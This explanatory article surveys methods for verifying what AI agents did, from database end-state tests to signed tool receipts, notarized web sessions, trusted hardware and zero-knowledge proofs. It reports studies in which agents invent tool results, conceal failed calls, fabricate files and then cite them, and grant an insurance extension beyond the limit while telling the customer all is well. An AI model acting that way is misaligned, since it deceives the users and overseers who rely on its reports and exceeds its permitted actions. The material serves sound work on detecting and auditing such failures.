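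An agent can also write its actions in a form that makes mistakes easier to catch. An instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 changes the wrong text if somebody has added a line above them. When Althoubi shifted files by one line, 99.1% of edits by line number corrupted the file without an error. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never did this, because they failed if the text didn't match. Such checks can't show whether an action is a good idea, so a valid command to delete the wrong folder would still pass.

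### Testing the final state

A run can pass every check on its individual calls and still leave the job undone. Testers can check for this by comparing the records an agent leaves with the records it should have left. Li, Ko and colleagues did this in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), using ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test system that simulates five companies, including a hotel booking service and an insurer. Each of its 507 tasks starts from a fixed database, and a model plays the customer. At the end, code compares the whole database with an expected version, so the agent can use any sequence of steps that produces the expected result.

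Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent says it has added the request, but the booking's field for special requests is still empty. Reading back the booking would have caught this.

Li and colleagues describe another failure, which reading back the record would not have caught. A customer asked for more time to pay an insurance bill. The agent looked up the account and found two extensions in the past 12 months, the maximum for that customer. It granted a third, closed the support ticket and told the customer that everything was in order. Every tool call succeeded, and the record correctly showed three extensions. Catching the error required checking that number against the limit of two.

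Across 12 models, 79,853 of 121,680 runs failed. In 53,697 of the failures (67%), the run looked complete. The agent had made at least one call that changes records, its last tool result contained no explicit error, and it ended with a normal closing message. Even if all 41,827 successful runs looked complete too, at least

53,697 / (53,697 + 41,827) ≈ 56%

of the complete-looking runs had failed. Several of the 12 models were weak, so the share would be lower for the best ones. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts, and it completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 attempts.

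In 98.95% of the failures, the final database differed from the expected one. This figure isn't very informative, because the database comparison decides whether a run fails in most tasks. Of the failed runs, 78% left a wrong value in some field, 43% made a change that the task didn't call for and 25% lacked a required change. A run could have more than one of these errors.

The comparison can be too strict. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a task in which an agent must not change a hotel booking without a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B changed it anyway in 15 of 20 attempts. After further training that used the results of such checks as the reward, it left the booking alone in all 20, but one attempt still failed because a tag was missing from the records. The comparison can also be too lenient. In 477 of the 507 tasks it ignores the agent's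 final message, so an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly to the customer still passes.

Testers know the correct final state because they wrote the task. An operator whose agent serves real customers usually doesn't know it and has to rely on post-conditions written in advance.

### Asking an independent source

An agent can also compare a result with a second source. A sales dashboard adds little support for the revenue figure if it reads the same orders table, because it is missing the same orders. Bank deposits are better evidence, since a failed upload from a branch office doesn't affect them.

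The benefit of several sources can be calculated for a yes-or-no question. Suppose each of three sources is wrong 10% of the time and the agent accepts the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Now suppose that half of each source's errors come from a shared origin. The origin is wrong 5% of the time, and all three sources are then wrong together. Otherwise, each source makes its own errors with probability e. To keep each source's total error at 10%, e must satisfy 0.05 + 0.95e = 0.10, which gives e ≈ 0.053. The probability of a wrong majority is then

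0.05 + 0.95 × (3e²(1 − e) + e³) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%.

If sources share half of their errors, the risk doubles, and adding more sources with the same origin can't bring it below 5%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes a similar lower limit for groups of language models that vote.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more when models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because a user may not know in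 advance which model is best.

Agents that read the same material don't verify it independently. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared one feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or a judge model with access to the original material reviewed their reports.

An agent can check whether two sources are independent by tracing each one back to where its information came from. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls this origin the evidence root. Two articles based on the same press release share a root, as do two queries to the same dataset, while two reporters who each witnessed an event have separate roots. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) turns this into a strict rule that two claims count as independent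 only if both have known roots and share none of them.

The rule is hard to apply when nobody has recorded where the reports originated. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested software that looks for copied news reports by checking whether each report adds new names or quotations. The software recognised most copies that a language model had reworded, but only 17% of real articles derived from a common source. A single missed copy is enough to make one source look like two. If software recognises each copy 90% of the time, and nine of ten reports are copies of the tenth, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%.

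Separate roots don't guarantee separate errors. Two reporters can interview different witnesses whom the same person has deceived.

### When a check is worth its cost

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a formula for deciding how much to check. For a single optional check on the input to a step, it reduces to

κ ≤ λ(1 − g)μρ.

Here κ is the loss from running the check, and λ is the loss from an error. The input is wrong with probability μ, and the check removes the error with probability ρ. The step goes wrong regardless of the input with probability g.

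If an error in a refund costs $300, and μ = 1%, ρ = 80% and g = 2%, the check saves an average of 300 × 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.8 ≈ $2.35, so it is worth running if it costs 10 cents. If an error costs only $5, the check saves about 4 cents and isn't worth running at that price. Recomputing a sum from truncated rows has a ρ of zero for errors caused by the missing rows, so it doesn't reduce that risk.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which can cost more than the check itself. If the check wrongly rejects 5% of correct inputs, and each rejection takes $20 of staff time to resolve, false alarms cost 0.99 × 0.05 × 20 ≈ $0.99 per refund. The check is still worthwhile at that rate, but at 15%, false alarms cost $2.97 per refund, which is more than the check saves.

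Agents can also save money by checking only at certain points. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested this with coding agents. Checks in the closing phase of a task covered 4% of the steps, and the agent solved 76.6% of the tasks at 1.29 times the original cost. Checks at every fifth step covered 21% of the steps, but the agent solved slightly fewer tasks (75.0%).

*RSure-Agent* (2026) reports that, for an agent that analyses satellite and aerial images, checking each tool result before adding it to the transcript raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, 1.2 points more than a method that checked and revised the finished answer. The best time to check probably depends on whether the agent can still fix a mistake afterwards. A coding agent can usually run its tests at the end and fix what fails, but a payment agent has to check the account number before sending the money.

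## Checking what the agent reports against what its tools returned

Suppose an agent with access to a user's mailbox writes, "You have three emails from Alice about the deadline." The agent can test its own search with the checks described above, but the user sees only the sentence. They can't tell whether the agent searched the mailbox at all, whether the search returned three messages, or whether any of them mentions a deadline.

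### What a supervisor can learn from text

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* contains two proofs about supervising a model through its text. The first concerns a model that answers from the question alone. Suppose the question is "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?", and the study exists in world A but not in world B. An honest model would answer correctly in world A and decline to answer in world B. But the model receives the same question in both worlds, so it responds with the same probabilities in both, like the agent that couldn't tell a genuine refund email from a forged one. It therefore can't be right more than half the time in both worlds.

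This proof doesn't apply to an agent with a search tool, because its search can return different results in the two worlds. The second proof is about training such an agent. A supervisor rewards the agent's answers and has a budget of B for verifying each one. Suppose the agent gives an answer whose verification would exceed this budget in both worlds. The supervisor sees the same question and answer in each world, with no verification result, so it gives the same reward. Training on this reward can't teach the agent to give the answer in world A and decline in world B.

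The paper's conclusion that no learning method can make the agent honest in both worlds is stronger than its proof supports. An agent might learn from questions that are easy to verify to decline to answer when its search finds nothing, and then do the same with questions that are hard to verify. A supervisor could also exceed B when checking a few randomly chosen answers, so that fabricated answers receive less reward on average.

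Adding judges doesn't help if each judge sees only text that the previous one passed on. The limit applies only to text, however, and the paper suggests giving the supervisor a measure of the model's uncertainty as well. If the model gives probability pᵢ to candidate i for the next token, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is low when one candidate dominates and high when many are about equally likely.

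Four small open models answered 200 questions, half of which had no answer, and were right 75.8% of the time. A checker then examined 30% of the responses and replaced fabrications with a refusal. Choosing which responses to check by their length raised accuracy to 87.6%, and choosing by entropy raised it to 90.2%. Choosing at random would have raised it to about 83% if the checker caught every error it examined. The models stated more confidence when they were fabricating, so their stated confidence was misleading.

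Entropy didn't identify invented citations, because the models wrote them with lower entropy than real ones. The paper therefore recommends looking up cited works separately. Entropy also doesn't show whether an agent called a tool, but the runtime records tool calls.

### Invented tool use and concealed failures

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In some runs, the agent received no tool output but still reported a result. The share of such runs ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3 8B, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%. The true rates are probably higher, because the rule for counting these runs missed about a third of the cases that a judge model found.

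Most of the invented results came from a flaw in the runtime. A model could write a tool call and a final answer in the same message, and the runtime would accept the answer without running the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model made no successful call. Qwen2.5 14B called tools in 61% of runs with this runtime and in 93.5% with its built-in format for tool calls. The rates therefore depend on both the model and the runtime. A developer could prevent much of the problem by rejecting any answer that comes with an unexecuted call.

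People who read only the answers often missed the problem. Three annotators compared 100 answers with short descriptions of the tasks, while software compared the traces with the correct tool results. In 18 cases, the software's verdict differed from the annotators' majority verdict. The tool results supported the software's verdict in 16 of these cases and the annotators' in none. In eight of the 18, the agent described a plausible result without running a tool.

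Agents can also hide a failed call. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that they couldn't complete as asked, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing.

| Obstacle | What the agent did | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The file reader is broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file lacks the information | Answered without reporting the gap | 76.4% |
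| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Used the other file without telling the user | 53.6% |
| There is no download tool | Created a fake version of the file | 22.3% |
| The file doesn't exist online | Created a fake version of the file | 45.0% |

Guo and colleagues call this deception, which they define as a report that makes a task look successful when the trace shows it failed. An agent can meet this definition without intending to mislead anyone. Many tasks required a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to mention a problem. When the researchers removed this requirement, the rate fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus and from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. In another test, they told three models not to guess and to report problems, and concealment fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. GPT-5 often created substitute files too, but it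 labelled them as synthetic, so the researchers counted it as honest in those cases.

Sethi and colleagues found a more effective instruction, which was to tell the model to begin each answer with "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". In their tests, where no tool ever supplied the requested value, this reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. Telling it only to verify the result reduced the rate to 6.5%. They also read the prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none specified what to do when a tool fails.

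Software can read the status line and warn the user, but the line is still the model's own report. Every tool result in the test was unusable, so the test doesn't show how often the model would write "FAILED" after a good result. False excuses may also depend on the prompt. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), Sethi and colleagues made tools fail without an error message and reported that models invented more policy restrictions when the prompt contained additional safety language.

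### Hashes and keyed signatures

A runtime runs the tools itself, so it can keep records that don't depend on what the model reports. It can use two standard cryptographic methods to make later changes to these records detectable.

A **hash function** turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. If a runtime stores the hash of a tool result, anyone who later receives the result can hash it again and see whether it has changed. But this check won't detect the change if an attacker can replace both the result and the stored hash.

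A **keyed signature** prevents this by adding a secret. For a message m and a secret key K, the runtime computes

s = HMAC(K, m),

where HMAC is a standard procedure that hashes the key together with the message. Somebody who has K can compute s again and compare. Without K, nobody can feasibly produce the right s for a new message. Signing and checking use the same key, so anyone who can check a signature can also forge one.

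### A receipt for three emails

Basu's NabaOS, the runtime described in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, signs a receipt for every tool call. The paper includes an example receipt for an email search.

| Field | Content | In the signature formula |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt ID | A unique identifier | Yes |
| Tool name | email_search | Yes |
| Input hash | Hash of the search terms | Yes |
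| Output hash | Hash of the complete result | Yes |
| Time | When the call took place | Yes |
| Result count | 3 | No |
| Facts | Sender "Alice", subject "Deadline update" | No |
| Duration | 150 milliseconds | No |

The check works as follows.

1. The user asks for messages from Alice.
2. The runtime runs the search, finds three messages, and signs and stores the receipt.
3. It sends the model the messages and the receipt's ID, but not the key.
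4. The model writes its answer. For each factual claim, it adds a label for the type of evidence and the ID of the receipt that supports it.
5. The runtime looks up each receipt, checks its signature and compares it with the claim.
6. The user sees the answer with a trust level, from "fully verified" to "ungrounded".

If the model writes that Alice sent five emails, the runtime finds a count of 3 and flags the claim. If the model never searched, it has no valid receipt to cite. The phrase "about the deadline" is harder to check. The printed receipt lists one subject line for three messages, so it supports the phrase for at most one of them.

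According to the paper, changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula leaves the count out. Someone who can edit stored receipts could therefore change a count of 3 to 5 without the key, and the signature would still match. A checker could catch this by counting the messages in the complete result, if the runtime kept it. Adding the count and the facts to the signed message would be simpler.

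ZeroClaw Labs' *Tool Receipts* documents another agent runtime with receipts based on this design. This runtime signs the full arguments and the full result. It creates a new key whenever the program restarts and never saves the old one. This makes the key harder to steal, but nobody can verify a receipt from before the restart.

The signature does less to catch the model's mistakes than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. A plain log that the model can't edit would expose the same invented calls and wrong counts. The Monitor that Kaynar and colleagues built, for example, compares answers with tool results without signing anything. A signature is useful when receipts pass through places where someone without the key could alter them.

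### Six kinds of claim

NabaOS sorts claims by their type of evidence, using categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy and later thinkers.

| Kind of claim | Example | What NabaOS checks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct result | "Alice sent you three emails." | The count and facts match the receipt |
| Inference | "Alice seems worried about the deadline." | The search returned emails from Alice |
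| Comparison | "This delay is like the one in March." | The comparison is valid |
| Outside source | "Reuters expects interest rates to rise." | The agent fetched a Reuters page |
| Absence | "Bob sent no emails." | The search returned nothing |
| Ungrounded | "Alice is usually late." | Nothing, so it flags the claim |

These labels give the user more information than "verified" or "unverified" would. A user who sees that the agent inferred Alice's worry can read the emails and judge for themselves.

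The checks differ greatly in strength. For a direct result, software compares two numbers or names. For an inference, it confirms only that the premises exist, so "Alice seems delighted" would pass as easily as "Alice seems worried". For an outside source, it confirms that the agent fetched a page, but the page may not contain the claim. The paper's step-by-step procedure has no step for comparisons. The absence check would have passed the agent that searched a chat workspace with a malformed query, because that search did return nothing.

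The model labels its own claims and may label them wrongly. If it labels a guess about Alice's mood as a direct result, the runtime has to detect that the receipt contains no such fact, which is harder than comparing counts. Models also sometimes omit the labels. Claude included them in about 92% of its responses, GPT-4 in 88%, and open models in 85%. NabaOS treats every claim in an unlabelled response as ungrounded.

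### The test on constructed answers

The test used 1,800 constructed answers in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained an error, with 200 answers for each type of error.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as a different sender | 89.1% |
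| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

NabaOS took less than 15 milliseconds per answer and wrongly flagged 4% of correct answers. The best alternative, a trained classifier, detected 68% of errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct answers.

The published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but each type of error was equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates, which is 87.2%. The rates also can't come from simple counts out of 200, since 94.2% of 200 is 188.4.

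It is also unclear how well the results carry over to real mistakes. The test simulated an invented tool call by inserting a receipt ID that didn't exist, which is easy to detect with a lookup. A real agent might cite a genuine receipt from a different search, or make the claim without an ID.

Ordinary prose causes false alarms too. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool result. By a rough measure of correctness, only 24% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers. The rule was therefore worse than withholding answers at random, partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates.

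### Valid receipts for wrong answers

A receipt shows what a tool returned, but the tool may have been wrong. The agent that received half of the orders and reported revenue of 32,000 would have a valid receipt for those rows, and its sum would match them, so NabaOS would not flag the error. The NabaOS paper states this limit and warns that "fully verified" means only that an answer agrees with its receipts.

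An agent can also create the evidence it relies on. Some of the agents that Guo and colleagues tested wrote a fake report, saved it under the requested name and then used it as if they had downloaded it. A runtime would sign a valid receipt for reading that file. To catch this, a checker would have to notice that the agent had created the file earlier in the same run.

A receipt may also match what the agent reported but come from a call that doesn't answer the user's question. Gurram changed one argument in an agent's first tool call, for example the city in a temperature lookup from London to Manchester, and let the agent continue with the result. Agents failed 286 of the 516 tasks that they had solved without the change. In the London example, the receipt would contain the temperature that the agent reported, but it would be the temperature in Manchester. The input hash in a NabaOS receipt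 doesn't reveal the city, so a checker also needs the arguments themselves.

### Binding each claim to its evidence

Later designs check more of the connection between a claim and its evidence. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, lets an agent finish only if it submits a certificate. For each value in the answer, the certificate lists the receipts behind it and the operation that produces it from them, such as a count or a sum. Suppose the user wants to know how many emails Alice sent this week. Software then checks that

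1. the answer contains every value the task requires, here the number of emails;
2. each receipt exists, belongs to this task and records a successful call;
3. the receipts cover the right person and dates;
4. repeating the operation on the recorded results gives the same value.

If the task asked about London, a receipt for Manchester would fail the third check.

Liu tested this on 288 answers with deliberate faults and 36 correct answers. The software accepted none of the faulty answers and all of the correct ones. A stopping rule from existing agent software accepted 252 of the faulty answers. A language model that read the whole trace accepted 56 of them and rejected 18 of the correct ones. Liu chose faults that the checks should catch, which makes the software's result on the faulty answers less impressive. In a further test, agents continued working from incomplete evidence. With the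 software, they stopped too early with an unsupported answer in none of 66 runs, compared with 40 of 66 under the existing rule, but needed about one more turn on average.

Somebody has to write the requirements for each kind of task in advance. This is practical for counts and totals, but a fixed list of operations can't derive "Alice seems worried" from three emails.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, address a different weakness. An answer can have a genuine citation and a genuine log that don't belong together, for example if somebody attaches Monday's answer to Tuesday's log. Their receipts therefore combine all the parts in one hash. In simplified form, it is

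D = H(steps ∥ claim ∥ position ∥ passages ∥ versions),

where ∥ joins texts together. The inputs are the recorded steps of the run, the exact claim, its position in the answer, the source passages and the versions of the sources. Replacing any one of them changes D.

The researchers made 1,280 swaps of this kind, and the software detected 1,275. When they moved a claim from one run to another, separate citations and logs exposed the swap in 18.0% of cases. Giving the citations and logs the same run number raised this to 22.7%, and the combined hash raised it to 99.2%. But the hash uses no secret key, so anyone who can rewrite the entire record can also compute a new hash. Hu and colleagues state that their design relies on an honest recorder.

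A correct receipt also doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. The simplest test in the paper accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the passage. Suppose Alice wrote "The deadline is now Monday" and the agent reports "The deadline is now Friday". Four of the five words match, so the test accepts the false claim. In a set of 20 cases, this test accepted 8 of the 11 unsupported claims. A stricter test, which also compared numbers and names and checked for contradictions, accepted none of those 11, but it accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a larger, independently labelled set.

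Narrow claims are easier to check. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) studies collections of facts assembled by agents, where a receipt lists the facts that a summary depends on. After a cleanup removed some of these facts, a policy that could only keep or delete whole summaries deleted all 35 that were affected. With a receipt for each sentence, software could delete only the unsupported sentences and keep at least part of 33 summaries. This required the model to write shorter sentences, of about 7 words instead of 16. For the mailbox, it might write "Alice sent three emails" and "One has the subject 'Deadline update'". These are easier to verify than the original sentence, but a long report in this style would be tedious to read.

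### Separate keys for different sources

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) uses a private key to sign receipts and a public key to check them, so a user can verify a receipt without being able to forge one. A separate program between the agent and its tools holds the private key, so the agent's own code can't reach it. For each call, this program records whether the tool succeeded, reported an error, rejected the request before running it, or crashed.

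Each kind of source, such as the user's statements, verified tool results or inferences, has its own signing key. The software has no function for signing the model's own prose or untrusted web text. The agent's memory database accepts only signed entries, so an unsupported sentence can't enter it as a tool result. This enforces a distinction similar to the one between observers and generators. In the tests, the database rejected all 100 unauthorized entries and accepted all 200 authorized ones. However, the software derives all the keys from a single master seed, so anyone who has the seed can sign as any source.

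Epistemic Guard also checks the agent's messages to the user. A small language model looks for claims that the agent has completed an action, such as sending an email, and software then looks for a receipt of a successful tool call with the same target. This check was right on 93.2% of 250 stored examples. But 100 of the examples came from chats without tools, where no claim of a completed action could be true and the software had no receipts to match.

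Maxwell then tested it on 60 answers from agents with working tool connections. Accuracy fell to 76.7%, still above the 58.3% achieved without receipts. It caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 honest answers. In seven of these, the agent had written that it attempted something and failed, so a user who relied on the flags would distrust some agents for reporting failures honestly. The other six involved tools whose names the software didn't recognize.

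The program can sign only calls that pass through it, so an agent that can also run shell commands directly can act without leaving a receipt. If a tool falsely reports success, the program still signs the report, as NabaOS would.

The operator may have the private key even when the model doesn't. *Notarized Agents* (2026) compares several receipt schemes and points out that in some of them the operator's side holds the signing key. Such a scheme is enough for a user who trusts the operator and worries only about the model's mistakes, but not for the bank deciding on a loan, because the company applying for the loan could sign receipts for calls that never took place.

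## Proving to an outsider what an agent did

The company applying for the bank loan controls its agent's runtime, so besides signing false receipts, it could change a tool result before the model reads it, use a cheaper model than the one it names, or rewrite the model's answer.

Grigor and colleagues mention real cases of this kind. Developers have posed as their own agents to make money, and others allegedly altered an agent's outputs to promote digital tokens or approve salary payments. The cited evidence is weak because it consists of posts on X, but operators clearly have the means and a motive.

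### Why a secure connection isn't proof

Web services protect their traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind "https" addresses. The applicant might offer the bank a recording of its agent's TLS session with a data service, but the recording would prove nothing because of how TLS works.

1. The server proves its identity with a public-key signature, and the two computers agree on secret session keys.
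2. The sender of each message adds a code that it computes from the message and a session key, much like the keyed signatures on tool receipts.
3. The receiver uses the same key to check the code.

The applicant's computer can therefore use the shared keys to compute a valid code for a message the server never sent. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) identifies these keys as the main obstacle to proving where web data came from. TLS still protects the applicant, who knows it didn't forge the message, but the bank can't rule out forgery. The server could solve the problem by adding a public-key signature to its data, but every service would have to change its software and could refuse to sign data it didn't want to share.

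### Notarized web transcripts

A notary is a second computer that takes part in the session so that the applicant never controls the session keys alone. The server needs no changes. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (Kalka and Kirejczyk, 2024) explains the cryptography behind one such system.

The keys come from a calculation with a public point G on an elliptic curve. Anyone with a secret number a can publish a·G, and recovering a from a·G is meant to be infeasible. Let the applicant's secret be c, the notary's n and the server's s. The server receives (c + n)·G and computes

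s·(c + n)·G = c·(s·G) + n·(s·G).

The applicant can compute only the term with c, and the notary only the term with n. The session then runs as follows.

1. The applicant and the notary turn their two terms into session keys that neither holds alone. They do this with secure two-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs.
2. They encrypt the request together and send it. To the server, this looks like an ordinary session.
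3. When the encrypted reply arrives, the applicant commits to it, which fixes the text without revealing it. The applicant has to do this before it could learn enough to forge a reply.
4. The notary signs the commitment.
5. The applicant shows the bank the parts it wants to reveal, and the bank checks them against the notary's signature and the server's identity.

This proves that a particular server sent a particular text. The notary never sees the text, but the bank has to trust the notary not to give its share of the keys to the applicant. The applicant therefore can't act as its own notary. Several organizations could share the role, so the applicant would have to corrupt more than one.

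The applicant can hide details such as account numbers, and DECO can prove that a balance exceeds $40,000 without revealing the balance. But Zhang and colleagues warn that an applicant who can hide text can also quote out of context. If a page lists revenue of 48,750 for last year and 32,000 for this year, the applicant could reveal only "revenue: 48,750", as if it were this year's figure. The proof therefore also has to show where on the page the text appeared.

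The bank should also ask who runs the server. If the applicant runs the orders service, it can enter false orders in the database, and the notarized transcript will still be valid. A transcript from a payment company that the applicant doesn't control would be better evidence.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The hardware can also sign a report on the program it has loaded, a process called remote attestation. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used remote attestation to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a particular safety filter.

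1. The hardware loads f and records a measurement m, which is a hash of the program.
2. The program computes the output r = f(x, s).
3. It also computes a hash d of x and r, and the hardware signs m and d.
4. The user hashes the published code and compares the result with m, hashes x and r and compares the result with d, and checks the signature with a public key from the chip maker or cloud provider.

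The user can also supply a fresh random number for the hardware to sign, so that the operator can't reuse an old report (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026).

In Jin and colleagues' system, f contains the public filter, and the developer's private agent is the secret input. They simulated 210 attacks that changed the filter, the signed report or the answer, and the checks caught all of them. Responses took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine, and the hardware cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104.

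Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether the program works as intended. One tested filter recognized only 54% of unsafe examples, and a dishonest developer can study its public code to find ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that if the code is secret, a verifier can't learn what the program does from its hash. One solution is for an auditor to inspect the code and publish the findings with the hash.

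The bank must also trust the chip maker and, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), whoever has physical possession of the running machine. This is a serious weakness if the applicant owns the machine. In 2025, researchers disclosed attacks that place a device between a computer's memory and its memory slots. They used one device, which cost less than $1,000 to build, to extract attestation keys. An operator with such a key can sign a report for a program that never ran. AMD doesn't plan to fix the problem on its processors because its design doesn't cover physical attacks, according to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

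*TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that these attacks require physical access to the machine, so guarded data centres offer better protection. The bank could insist on hardware that the applicant can't touch, but this would not have stopped the attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), which used only software to extract a root secret from an older line of AMD processors.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

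A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. Here the statement is that a program P, given a public input x and some private input, produces the output y. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces such proofs for ordinary programs.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the program, such as its hash.
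2. The operator runs the program and records the state of the virtual machine after every step, s₀, s₁, …, s_T.
3. Software turns the machine's rules into equations. If a step adds two numbers, for example, an equation requires the next state to contain their sum.
4. The operator computes a short proof that it has a sequence of states that satisfies every equation, starts from x and ends with y.
5. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, x and y, without rerunning the program or seeing the private input.

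Checking a proof takes milliseconds, but Grigor and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that producing one took 100 to 10,000 times as long as running the program. A proof for a small image-recognition network with 61,000 parameters took about 15 seconds to produce, and large language models have billions. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* cites a newer system for agents, which takes minutes per query.

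The verifier doesn't need to trust a notary or a chip maker, but the proof, like all of these methods, depends on cryptography. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported in December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't name the algorithms.

A zero-knowledge proof also doesn't show where the input came from. The applicant could give false orders to a program that adds them correctly, and the proof would still be valid. To prevent this, the bank could also require a notarized transcript of the orders. Zhou (2026) points out in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that an agent can acquire new tools while its program stays the same, so a commitment to the program doesn't cover them. Zhou's agent certificates therefore include a hash of the complete list of tools.

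Zhou also describes a cheaper method, in which the verifier reruns some of the agent's recorded steps with the same model and compares the outputs. If a share ε of the steps would fail this check, then n randomly chosen steps all pass with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If all n pass, a verifier who accepts a risk α of being fooled can conclude that

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

With n = 100 and α = 5%, at most about 3% of the steps would fail. The method requires a model that gives nearly the same output whenever it receives the same input. Zhou tested nine models and found that their consistency differed by a factor of 5.8.

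### Receipts from the service that acted

The service that receives an agent's request can also sign a receipt. *Notarized Agents* proposes a protocol for this, named Sello. For example, if a user's agent runs on another company's servers and asks a payment service to send money, the payment service can sign a receipt for that request.

1. The agent presents an access token that contains the user's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the operator can't substitute a different key.
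2. The service makes the payment or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and the reply.
4. It encrypts the receipt for the user, signs it and publishes it in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
5. The user searches the log for the token's hash, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

The operator can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the service's signing key. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, and checking one takes about 0.28. The main obstacle is that services have to choose to sign receipts, and as of May 2026 none did.

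The user has to trust the service not to conspire with the operator. Missing receipts are also hard to interpret, because the agent may have done nothing or may have used a service that doesn't issue receipts. The user can verify that a receipt is in the log, but not that a search returned every matching receipt. If a search returns only 10 of 20 matching receipts, those 10 still pass every check.

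The protocol suits a user who distrusts the company that runs their agent. It is less useful to the bank in the loan example, because the services encrypt the receipts for the agent's owner. That owner is the loan applicant, who could show the bank only the favourable receipts. *Notarized Agents* suggests a future version that also encrypts receipts for a second recipient, such as a regulator.

### VET: a different proof for each component

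An agent combines model calls, tool calls and ordinary code, and no single method suits all of them. VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), the framework that Grigor and colleagues developed, lets each component have its own kind of proof. An **agent identity document** lists the components:

AID = ((core, V_core), {(t, V_t) for each tool t}).

Each pair contains a description of a component and the information needed to verify it. For a model that the agent reaches over the web, the pair contains the model's name, its web address and the notary's public key. It also includes the hashes of two short programs, one that builds the web request from the agent's transcript and one that extracts the text and tool calls from the reply. The agent's ID is a hash of the whole document, so replacing the model or adding a tool changes the ID.

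An output counts as authentic if it appears, as text or as the input to a tool, in a valid trace of the agent the document describes. The operator attaches a proof to each output, and the scheme must meet two requirements.

- **Completeness.** The verifier accepts every authentic output that comes with an honestly produced proof.
- **Soundness.** An operator with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept an output that isn't authentic. "Negligible" means that as the security parameter λ (roughly, the key length) grows, the chance eventually falls below 1/λᵏ for every k.

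The verifier checks the proof for each model call and tool call, then checks that the calls are consistent with each other. For example, the price that a tool returned has to appear in the next transcript the model receives. Grigor and colleagues prove that if the proofs for the individual components are complete and sound, so is the combined proof. An operator could pass off a false output only by forging at least one component's proof. If the chance of forging each of n proofs is at most δ, the chance of forging at least one of them is at most nδ.

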